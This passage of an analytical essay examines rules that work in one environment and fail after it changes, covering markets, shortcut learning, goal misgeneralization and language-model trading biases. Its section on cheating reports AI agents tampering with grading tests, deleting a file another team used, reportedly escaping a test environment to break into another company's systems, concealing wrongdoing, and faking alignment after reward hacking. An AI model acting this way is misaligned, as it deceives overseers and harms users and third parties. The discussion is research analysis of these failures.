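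The reply is also less useful for claims about the past. Costello and colleagues accept that an experiment can show that a psychological mechanism exists without showing that it evolved by selection. They want several kinds of evidence for selection. In their main example, the hypothesis failed because the behaviour it predicted did not appear. Even if the behaviour had appeared, that would not have shown whether it had ever been useful.

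### A four-part test

A claim of misfire should therefore have to pass a test that covers both the past success and the present failure.

1. Someone states a model before seeing the result. The model names the rule, the measure of success and the feature of the environment that the rule depends on.
2. The rule does better than the available alternatives in the earlier environment.
3. The rule fails in the predicted direction after a specified change to that feature, but not after changes that leave the feature alone. Otherwise the failure may have another cause.
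4. Performance recovers after refitting. If people adopt a rule suited to the new conditions and do just as badly, the old rule was not the problem.

None of the examples above passes every part.

| Case | Model stated in advance | Success in the earlier environment | Predicted failure after the change | Recovery after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayflies on asphalt | For the test surfaces, not the road | Yes, at the creek | Yes | Not observed |
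| Butterflies in Nevada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, newcomers replaced them |
| Symbols learned in pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the rule is disputed | Not tested |

Researchers most often leave out recovery, though it can be easy to include. Bavard and colleagues gave no feedback after recombining the symbols, so participants had no chance to improve. Wagner and colleagues gave feedback at this stage in some tasks, but analysed only the first one or two choices, before people could learn much from it.

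### The adaptive markets hypothesis on the test

Lo's hypothesis does best on the first part where it is most mathematical. Brennan and Lo published their model of probability matching ten years before Lo and colleagues tested it with pictures of film stars, and the experiment could have contradicted it. But the model assumes an earlier environment in which a population faced shared risks to reproduction, and nobody has measured how well matching worked there.

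The general hypothesis is much harder to contradict because it permits every outcome. If a market becomes efficient, its traders have adapted, and if it doesn't, they are still adapting. Lo even allows for an environment that changes so often that people never find the best rule. All of this may be true, but the hypothesis doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

Lo's explanation of market panics has the same problem. In a passage that Goodhart quotes, Lo writes that periods when panic removes the usual reward for taking risk can last "for months or, in extreme cases, for decades". Almost any run of poor returns would fit a range that wide. Goodhart also points out that many people sell in a crash because they have to, for example to repay debts. Those sales don't come from an old rule for escaping predators, and Goodhart says that neither he nor Lo knows how many sales are forced and how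 many come from panic.

The evidence is better for trading strategies, because their earlier environment is on record. In 2009, Christopher Neely, Paul Weller and Joshua Ulrich tested rules for trading currencies based on past exchange rates, using data from after the original studies. The profits of the 1970s and 1980s were real, but the simplest rules had stopped being profitable by the early 1990s. Profits from less-studied rules had declined but probably not disappeared. This fits Lo's account of competition and is hard to reconcile with a market that was efficient all along. The evidence satisfies the second part of the test and some of the third, though the study did not isolate the change that ended the profits. It also concerns rules that people had used for a few decades at most, so it can't show whether loss aversion or overconfidence was useful to our ancestors.

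Changes in market regulation allow a stricter test. In 2016, US regulators raised the smallest permitted step in quoted share prices from one cent to five for about 1,200 small companies, left it unchanged for a comparison group, and reversed the change two years later. Before looking at the results, researchers with access to traders' accounts could choose strategies that were profitable with one-cent steps and publish predictions of how much those strategies would lose and how quickly traders would adjust. If Lo is right, experienced users of those strategies should at first do worse than newcomers in the affected shares but not in the others, and the gap should close as they learn. If the experienced users did equally badly in both groups of shares, or newcomers did no better than them, the old rule would not explain their losses.

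## Shortcuts that AI systems learn in training

AI developers choose the examples or rewards that a system learns from, and they can later change one feature of its environment at a time. Such experiments have found many rules that work in training but fail afterwards. Some lead to wrong predictions, while others leave the system's skills intact but direct them at the wrong goal.

### Why training favours shortcuts

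A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the network on examples, scores the outputs and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score, then repeats this many times. The score depends only on the outputs for the training examples, so two rules that produce the same outputs on those examples get the same score, even if they would behave differently on other inputs.

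Suppose every photograph of a cow in the training data also shows grass, and no other photograph does. A network that detects cows and a network that detects grass will both score 100% on that data. A million more photographs of the same kind would not distinguish the two networks, because they would agree on those too.

Which rule the network learns then depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training method to produce some rules more readily than others. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect networks to learn easier rules, which either use simpler features or lead to reward more often during training. Grass is a fairly uniform green texture, whereas cows vary in colour and posture, so the network may well learn to detect grass first. Once its training score is perfect, further training will hardly change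 the rule.

A shortcut can even score higher than the intended rule. Suppose 95% of the paralegals in a set of biographies are women and 95% of the attorneys are men. A network that predicts occupation only from the work each biography describes will sometimes confuse the two. If it also uses gender, it will make fewer mistakes on the training data.

In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued in *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* that many seemingly unrelated failures of AI came from shortcuts. One of their examples was a system that recognised cows in ordinary photographs but not away from grass. Developers have since moved on to language models. They train these models on huge amounts of text, then reward them for answers that people or automatic graders approve of. The models can learn other shortcuts, such as agreeing with the user, preferring option A in multiple-choice questions,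 or guessing confidently when they don't know. Agents, models that can take actions such as running programs, may also learn to tamper with the tests used to grade them.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can predict something very accurately without learning the laws behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

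The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the mass of the planet times the mass of the sun, divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that already used Newton's law to predict orbits should have needed only a few examples to learn the forces, but this one predicted them badly. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas. All were wrong, and three did not include distance. The same search found Newton's law for a model with direct access to the planets' masses, positions and velocities.

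Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn which next moves are legal. After training on lists of moves, the networks usually predicted a legal next move. But when the researchers had a network reconstruct the board, it often produced one with pieces in the wrong places but the same legal moves as the real board. A network that has to predict only the next move doesn't need to distinguish between two boards with the same legal moves.

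*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues had set up their network. Their network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It never learned this accurately, so it had no reliable way to calculate distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added small errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to tolerate its own errors.

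They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Under Newton's laws, two are enough if the time between them is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

When the network was given only two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When it was given 100, they could read the force less accurately (R² ≈ 0.9), but they could read the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998). The network given 100 positions had learned something closer to Kepler's description of planetary motion, which describes the elliptical orbits without explaining their cause.

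The ellipse rule also made better predictions, because an error in any one point matters less when a curve is fitted to 100 of them. It therefore suited the conditions of training. Liu and colleagues speculate that it would fail in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. A test could simulate a collision that knocks a planet onto a new path. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 past positions should make wrong predictions until most of those positions come from the new path, while a network that uses only the last two should recover almost immediately.

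The two studies also used different standards. Liu and colleagues showed that the network contained information about force, but not that it would use this information in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

### When users change

Conditions change in unplanned ways after language models are deployed. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied prompts, the requests people type, from a collection of a million sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They trained fairly small language models on prompts from one period, group of users or location and tested them on prompts from another, in 192 combinations. Another AI model compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test, and judged which were better.

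| What changed after training | Similarity of old and new prompts (0 to 1) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples of prompts had a similarity of 0.96. The study's main figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons the models lost, not how much worse their answers got. With the passage of time alone, the models did only slightly worse than their competitors.

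The similarity of the prompts does not explain the results well. Prompts from different groups of users were more alike than prompts from different periods, but the models did much worse across groups than across periods. Part of the reason may be that both models in the comparisons over time had trained on the earlier months, whereas the models in the comparisons between groups had trained on different people's prompts. The study also doesn't show that the models relied on shortcuts, since a model may do badly on an unfamiliar kind of request simply because it wasn't trained on similar ones.

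Researchers can detect a shortcut by changing a detail of a problem that should not affect the method for solving it. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, changed the numbers in school mathematics problems without making the numbers much larger or changing the solution steps. On GSM8K, a widely used set of problems, the accuracy of three models fell by 12 to 26 percentage points. On two sets of shorter and more regular problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

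The models' lower accuracy on the altered problems suggests that they had partly fitted their answers to familiar versions of the GSM8K problems. But Barker and colleagues altered only problems that a model had already solved. If a model had solved some of them by luck, its accuracy would fall on a second attempt even without a shortcut. Retesting the models on the original problems would show how much of the fall was due to luck.

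Developers can try to correct for a shift by giving more weight to training examples that resemble those in deployment. If students write 10% of the training prompts but 40% of later ones, each student's prompt should get four times its original weight. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) points out that such corrections work only for differences the model can detect. If nothing in a prompt reveals that its author is a student, or if the model loses that information when it converts the text into numbers, the correction will miss the change. Lin and colleagues instead calculate how badly a model could perform, given an assumption about how much the missing information matters.

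### Removing a known shortcut

If people know which shortcut a model uses, they can reduce its effect without retraining the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, do this by editing the text the model reads. For example, if a model relies on gender to decide whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, they create one version about a man and one about a woman, then average the model's predictions for the two.

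In the earlier example, where 95% of paralegals are women and 95% of attorneys are men, gender changes the odds by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Suppose the work described in a biography implies an 80% chance that the person is an attorney, or odds of 4 to 1. If the biography is about a man, the model's odds rise to 76 to 1, or 99%. If it is about a woman, they fall to 4 to 19, or 17%. The average of the two probabilities is 58%.

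Simple averaging therefore treats men and women alike and correctly ranks people by how likely they are to be attorneys, but it gives the wrong probability. A more elaborate method gives more weight to the version of the text to which the model assigns a higher probability. In theory this recovers the correct 80%, but it depends on assumptions that often fail in practice.

Matton and colleagues trained six models on biographies with a link of this strength between gender and occupation, then reversed the link in the test data. In one version of the experiment, the models ranked a random attorney and a random paralegal in the right order only 27% of the time, worse than guessing. A method that chose between simple and weighted averaging raised this to 93%, close to the 94% achieved by models trained on data with no such link. The failure is nearly a clear case of a misfire, because reversing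 the link caused it and training on data without the link largely prevented it. However, the researchers built the link into the training data themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common such shortcuts are.

They also had models without this extra training judge solutions to mathematics problems after reading the user's opinion of each solution. When the opinions were mostly misleading, the models ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only 11% of the time. Averaging the models' judgments over the possible opinions raised this to 61%, so agreeing with the user had hidden some ability to judge the solutions, but not much.

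The main limitation is that someone has to know the shortcut in advance. The method cannot help with a clue that nobody has noticed.

### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent's only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

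This is a failure of goals rather than of prediction. The agents kept their skills but used them to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. Both goals had earned the same number of points in training.

Agents that ignore the coin still pick it up when it is in their way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent used to measure how often an agent would get the coin in passing.

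When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to seek it. If an agent that always runs right gets a moved coin 55.5% of the time, moving the coin in 2% of levels lowers its average score by only 0.02 × 0.445 × 10 = 0.089 points per level. This difference of less than 1% in the score was enough to favour the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of it.

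Variety was less effective in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large.

The training data does not always make the intended goal clear. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape was supposed to matter, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the developers wanted the agent to reach lines.

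In the experiment most like a biological misfire, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although they needed only half the keys. Langosco and colleagues compare goals of this kind to people's desire for food, which evolution produced because it helped our ancestors reproduce.

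### Cheating as a shortcut

The scoring in CoinRun was correct, since agents earned points only for getting the coin. In other cases, developers cannot directly score what they want. For example, they may want an agent to fix a program but reward it whenever the program passes a set of tests. The agent can then earn the reward by changing the tests instead of fixing the program. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

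Suppose honest work passes the tests in 60% of tasks and tampering passes them in 95%, but a reviewer catches a fraction *d* of the tampering and gives no reward for it. Tampering earns more on average when

0.95 × (1 − *d*) > 0.6,

which is true if the reviewer catches less than about 37% of it. An agent that learns to tamper under these conditions has found the rule with the best training score. It fails only by the standard of the people who wanted a working program.

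In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differed greatly between Google's own models, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in only 8.0% of runs. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

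These are averages, so they do not show whether a model follows a stable rule. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The tracker also measures only what agents do, so it cannot show that they learned to cheat because it improved their training scores. To show that, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without scoring that rewards cheating.

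Some cheating works only because the task is a test. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solve problems using information they would not have in the situation the test imitates. An agent that looks up the published answer to a security exercise may get full marks, but the same rule will not work on a new security flaw, which has no published answer. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

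An agent that cheats may still understand the task. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that telling models not to cheat on cybersecurity problems reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, so the models could at least partly tell which actions counted as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which models admitted that they had done something wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards. The institute used an automated monitor that can miss cheating, so the true cheating rates may be higher than measured.

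Learning to cheat can also change a model's behaviour in other tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks in which cheating could earn rewards. The model learned to cheat, and also began to attempt sabotage, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the training had rewarded. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

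When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Cheating earned rewards with or without that permission, so the rewards alone cannot explain the difference. The model may have learned to break rules when it lacked permission, and to do what the instructions allowed when it had it. If so, developers can influence which rule a model learns even when they fail to stop it from cheating.

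### What an agent must learn to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent cannot do well across a wide enough range of changes with shortcuts alone. It must have learned an approximate causal model, a description of which things in its environment affect which others and how strongly.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly predicting whether there will be a storm. Air pressure is low on 30% of days. Storms occur on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. The agent can see a barometer and learns to predict a storm whenever the needle is low. While the barometer works, the agent is right 87% of the time. If the needle gets stuck at low, the agent predicts a storm every day and is right only 31% of the time. An agent that knows the needle is stuck, and that needles don't cause storms, would always predict fair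 weather and be right 69% of the time.

The theorem makes these main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. Predicting storms meets this condition, but playing CoinRun does not, because the agent's moves change where it is.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent copes with every local intervention on the environment, and with every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes one variable without taking account of the others, for example by fixing the needle at low.
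- The agent knows which change has occurred, but gets no further training. This is easier than having to work out what has changed, so the theorem also covers agents that can do that.
- After every such change, the agent's average payoff is within a small amount, *δ*, of the best possible.

The theorem can fail in some very finely balanced environments, but these are vanishingly rare among all possible ones.

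Richens and Everitt prove the result by showing how an observer could work out the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose someone covers the barometer, then lowers the air pressure with probability *r* and otherwise prevents any storm. The chance of a storm is now 0.8*r*. A perfect agent will start to predict storms when *r* rises above 0.625, because the chance of a storm then exceeds 50%. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.625 can calculate that low pressure leads to a storm with probability 0.5/0.625 = 80%. The observer can use other interventions to find the remaining probabilities and which variables affect which.

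If the agent's average payoff can be up to 0.02 points below the best possible, the agent may switch anywhere between *r* = 0.6125 and *r* = 0.6375. The observer's estimate will then be between 78.4% and 81.6%. Allowing a loss of 0.04 points roughly doubles this range. In general, for small losses, the possible error in the causal model grows in proportion to *δ*.

An agent that relies on a shortcut in place of a causal model must therefore do badly after at least one of these changes. The theorem does not determine which change, or whether the agent will ever encounter it. The agent with the barometer could work well for years if the needle never sticks. An agent that does well after only some of the changes may have learned only part of the causal model.

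Richens and Everitt also show that a causal model contains enough information to choose well after these changes, whatever the goal. An agent with such a model might still use it to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, so poor performance after a change does not prove that the agent lacks a causal model.

Other researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to series of decisions that affect the environment, as in a game. *General agents contain world models* (2025) takes a similar approach to agents that can achieve many different goals, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends its result to agents that act partly at random or cannot see their whole environment. But *General agents contain world models*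 also proves that an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its actions can perform perfectly without learning how its environment changes over time. If developers train an agent only on tasks where immediate results are all that matter, these theorems give no reason to expect it to learn how its environment changes.

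## Loss aversion, overconfidence and herding in language models

Much like investors, language models sometimes sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, give false answers without hedging, or repeat an analyst's opinion instead of forming their own. A model can come to resemble a biased person in two ways, but only one is like the process Lo describes.

### Copying people or earning points

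Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly written by people. If investors in that text hold on to falling shares, a model that predicts them well may do the same when asked to manage a portfolio. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for answers that score well. If confident guesses score better than admitting ignorance, the model can learn to guess, whether or not the people in its training text did.

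In Lo's account, a rule survives because it brought good results to the people who used it. Among the ways a language model can learn, only learning from scores works like this. A model that imitates investors picks up their biases because those biases help it predict what they will write, and it would do so even if the biases had lost all of them money.

Nobody can tell from a model's choices alone whether it copied a bias from human text or learned it from the way it was scored. The training text includes economics textbooks as well as investors' forum posts, so imitation can produce the textbook answer as easily as the human mistake. And a model scored like a student in an exam may learn to bluff without copying students who do.

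### Swapping the training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the origin of biases by swapping instruction data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They used two collections of this data, which consists of requests paired with good answers, and trained each model on each collection three times with different random seeds. This gave them 12 models to compare.

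They then measured 32 biases, including loss aversion. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, for example, the neutral version asks how much to allocate to some purpose, while the biased version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no systematic bias.

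Models that shared pretraining had more similar bias scores than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 on a scale where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

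Even 0.104 is low, so pretraining explains more than the instruction data does but leaves a lot unexplained. Instruction training also mattered. One test measured whether the believability of a conclusion affects a model's judgement of an argument's logic. Instruction training raised T5's score on this test from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most models still moved in the direction typical of their pretrained model. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of the bias, which instruction training then strengthened.

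This is evidence against instruction data as the main source, but it doesn't show that the models copied the biases from people. T5 and OLMo differ in design as well as in the text they were pretrained on, and either difference could matter. The experiment also didn't test learning from scores, because pretraining and instruction tuning both train a model to imitate text. To test this, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model with rewards that differ only in how heavily they penalise a wrong answer.

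### When guessing pays

Scoring explains confident guessing better than it explains the other biases. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 1% sure of an answer therefore still scores higher on average by giving it.

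Now suppose a wrong answer loses *k* points and "I don't know" still scores zero. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

on average, which is above zero only when *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence level *t*, the penalty should therefore be *t* / (1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) For 90%, it is 9 points.

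| Confidence in the answer | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. For the other 40, one responds "I don't know" while the other guesses and gets 8 right. The guesser wins by 68 points to 60 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but scores −28 if each one loses 3 points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing falsehoods.

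Guessing fits the adaptive account unusually well. The earlier environment is the test, where the success of guessing can be shown by arithmetic. The rule fails outside the test because people may lose far more from a wrong answer than from no answer, as when someone asks about the dose of a medicine.

The argument is weakest in linking tests to training. A test can shape a model only if developers train on questions with similar scoring, or use test results to choose between versions of a model. Both are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues argue from theory and did not train models under different penalties to see whether the guessing stopped.

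They also show that some false answers would occur even without such tests. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, even if the text contains no errors. These mistakes come from neither human overconfidence nor a scoring rule, but scoring may explain why later training doesn't teach the model to admit that it doesn't know.

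### Bluffing and overconfidence

A model can guess without being overconfident in the strict sense. It might correctly estimate that it has a 40% chance of being right and answer anyway because the test rewards guessing, like the walker who jumps at every rustle while knowing that most are harmless. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity contains information about whether their answers are accurate, so at least some guesses may be bluffs rather than overconfidence.

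Stated probabilities are better evidence of overconfidence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes KalshiBench, a study that asked leading models to forecast events that occurred after their training data ended. Every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made the problem worse. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would leave this overconfidence uncorrected, because a model gets the same score for a correct answer whether it claims to be 60% or 99% sure. But such scoring does not directly explain the overconfidence, because something else would have to produce it.

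Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which would also test how fixed the habit of guessing is. A model that adjusts to its circumstances should answer fewer questions when a mistake loses 9 points than when it loses 1. If it guesses equally often in both cases, it is following a rule that suits only the old scoring. In one discouraging example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

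### Selling winners and comparing rewards

There is less evidence about where loss aversion in language models comes from. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models, like people, were averse to losses and gave too much weight to small probabilities. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) looked for the disposition effect, which is selling winning investments and keeping losing ones, in artificial stock markets where every trader was a language model. The study used fourteen models in all.

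Each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability. The average dividend was 0.7, which is 5% of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout. The traders were more likely to be net sellers when the latest price was above the average price they had paid. This effect remained after Ouyang and Sui accounted for the traders' own price forecasts, and they report that it appeared across all fourteen models.

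However, this is hard to interpret because of how they measured gains. They treated the four original shares as if each trader had bought them at their true value of 14. If the price rises to 18, a trader who still holds only those shares has a "gain" by this measure. But selling at 18 is sensible whatever the trader paid, because 18 units of cash earn 0.9 in interest while the share pays only 0.7. A trader who cared only about value would therefore also tend to sell after such gains and not after losses. The problem is smaller for shares bought later at other prices.

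A cleaner experiment would set the price at 14 and tell some traders they had paid 10 for their shares and others they had paid 18. The two groups would act differently only if the purchase price influenced them.

Ouyang and Sui hypothesize that the models absorbed the disposition effect from human writing about markets. This is plausible, but they did not compare models with different training. Evidence of the disposition effect would not be evidence of loss aversion, either.

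Language models also seem to judge rewards relative to the other options, as Bavard and colleagues' participants did when they preferred a good symbol from a 10-cent pair to a bad one from a €1 pair. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) found signs of this bias. When they added explicit comparisons between outcomes to the prompt, models chose better within the familiar sets of options but worse among new combinations of those options. Here the earlier environment is the first part of the prompt, and the rule can fail later in the same prompt. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that a pretrained model with no further training represents relative values internally, which suggests that post-training is not needed to produce the bias.

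### Trusting a private signal

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated Cipriani and Guarino's herding experiment with language models in place of finance professionals. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Traders could also see the price and everyone's earlier trades.

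In the first version, where herding is never beneficial, the models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second, where herding is sometimes beneficial, the models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%.

Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal rational, but in the second version it often wasn't the most profitable choice. The models never herded, though doing so would have been more profitable in just over a third of their decisions. In about two-thirds of their explanations, they calculated the asset's value from the private signal alone, ignoring the information in earlier trades.

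In one case, four of the last six traders had sold and the price had fallen from 50 to 15.52. A model considered what to do if its own signal was bad. It reasoned that a bad signal leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so the asset must be worth 30 and was cheap. But the price already implied only a 15.52% chance, and a bad signal should have lowered that further:

0.3 × 0.1552 / (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) ≈ 7.3%.

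The model decided to pay 15.52 for an asset worth about 7.30. People in simpler cascade experiments also give their own signals too much weight, so the models were prone to a stronger form of a human error other than herding.

Hansen and Lee made the models herd by telling them when theory recommended it. Herding in the second version then rose from zero to 47% of decisions. In the first version, models ignored their own signals in 3.5% of decisions, down from 9.4%. These changes show that the models could partly follow expert advice, but not that a desire for profit made them herd. Behaviour hardly changed when the researchers merely told models to act as professional traders who maximise profit, or when they made the experimental currency worthless or worth a million pounds a unit.

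In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a conference response to the paper, Liu suggests a reason for the lack of herding. AI companies pay professionals to supply training material in their fields, and some of it may include explicit instructions not to herd. If so, the models' independence comes from those instructions and is weak evidence of what they absorbed from ordinary investors. Liu also asks what would count as private information outside the laboratory, since almost everything available to an AI system is public.

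Hansen and Lee found clearer evidence of imitation when they changed the colours that stood for good and bad news. Originally, white meant good news and blue meant bad news. Switching to green for good and red for bad made little difference on average. But when they used red for good and green for bad, the traders got a quarter of all decisions exactly backwards, selling on good news and buying on bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong in this way, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. The instructions explained what each colour meant, so the most likely reason for the mistake is that green usually means "up" in Western writing about finance.

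### Copying an analyst's rating

In a different setting, Hu and Zhao found that models do give weight to other people's opinions. They collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each of which began with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. They had a range of language models read the reports with the real rating, a false rating or no rating, and then give their own.

GPT-5 agreed with the analyst's rating in 87% of cases when it could not see the rating and 95% when it could. With a false rating at the top, it gave that rating in 34% of cases. It would have chosen the false rating on its own in at most about 13% of cases, because that is how often it disagreed with the analyst when it saw no rating. The false rating therefore changed its answer in at least a fifth of cases.

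Other models varied widely. Mistral-7B matched the false rating 60% of the time, while the oldest Gemma model matched it only 11% of the time, no more than one would expect if it had ignored the rating. Most of the models rejected the false rating more often than they accepted it, although Ren and colleagues summarise the study as showing that models largely copy whatever rating they see, even a fake one.

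Giving some weight to the rating is not clearly a mistake, because a reader who knows nothing else about an analyst might reasonably treat it as evidence. These ratings were poor guides to later share returns. They were right about 33% of the time, whereas calling every share neutral would have been right 40% of the time. But the models could not have learned that from the reports.

The two herding studies may not conflict, because they gave models different kinds of information. Hansen and Lee's traders had to infer what others knew from a list of purchases and sales, while Hu and Zhao put an expert's conclusion directly into the text. Models may rely more on stated opinions than on information they have to infer from behaviour. Researchers could test this by having each earlier trader in Hansen and Lee's experiment say whether the asset is probably worth 0 or 100. If models then herded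 too much, the form of the information would explain the difference. Ren and colleagues note that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

### Do AI traders create bubbles?

Studies of price bubbles also seem to disagree. Bubbles are one of the main harms that economists fear from herding, but they can also form without it, because traders who expect recent rises to continue can push a price up without copying each other.

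Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, concluded that language models generally trade close to an asset's true value. They used nearly the same market as Ouyang and Sui, with a true value of 14. In markets of people, the average price was typically about 21 units away from that value. With GPT-3.5 the gap was about 5, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was less than 1. (These figures are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.)

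The models did much better than people, but the individual results are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion. Henning and colleagues classed only two of the six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, as rational. They classed three as closest to human behaviour and the sixth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as erratic because it traded well below the true value. One of the three markets that mixed all six models produced a clear bubble.

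Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found a wider range of behavior among 15 models. Five formed bubbles, three stayed at or very near the true value, and seven did neither. In a bubble, the price of an asset worth 60 could rise to nearly 1,000.

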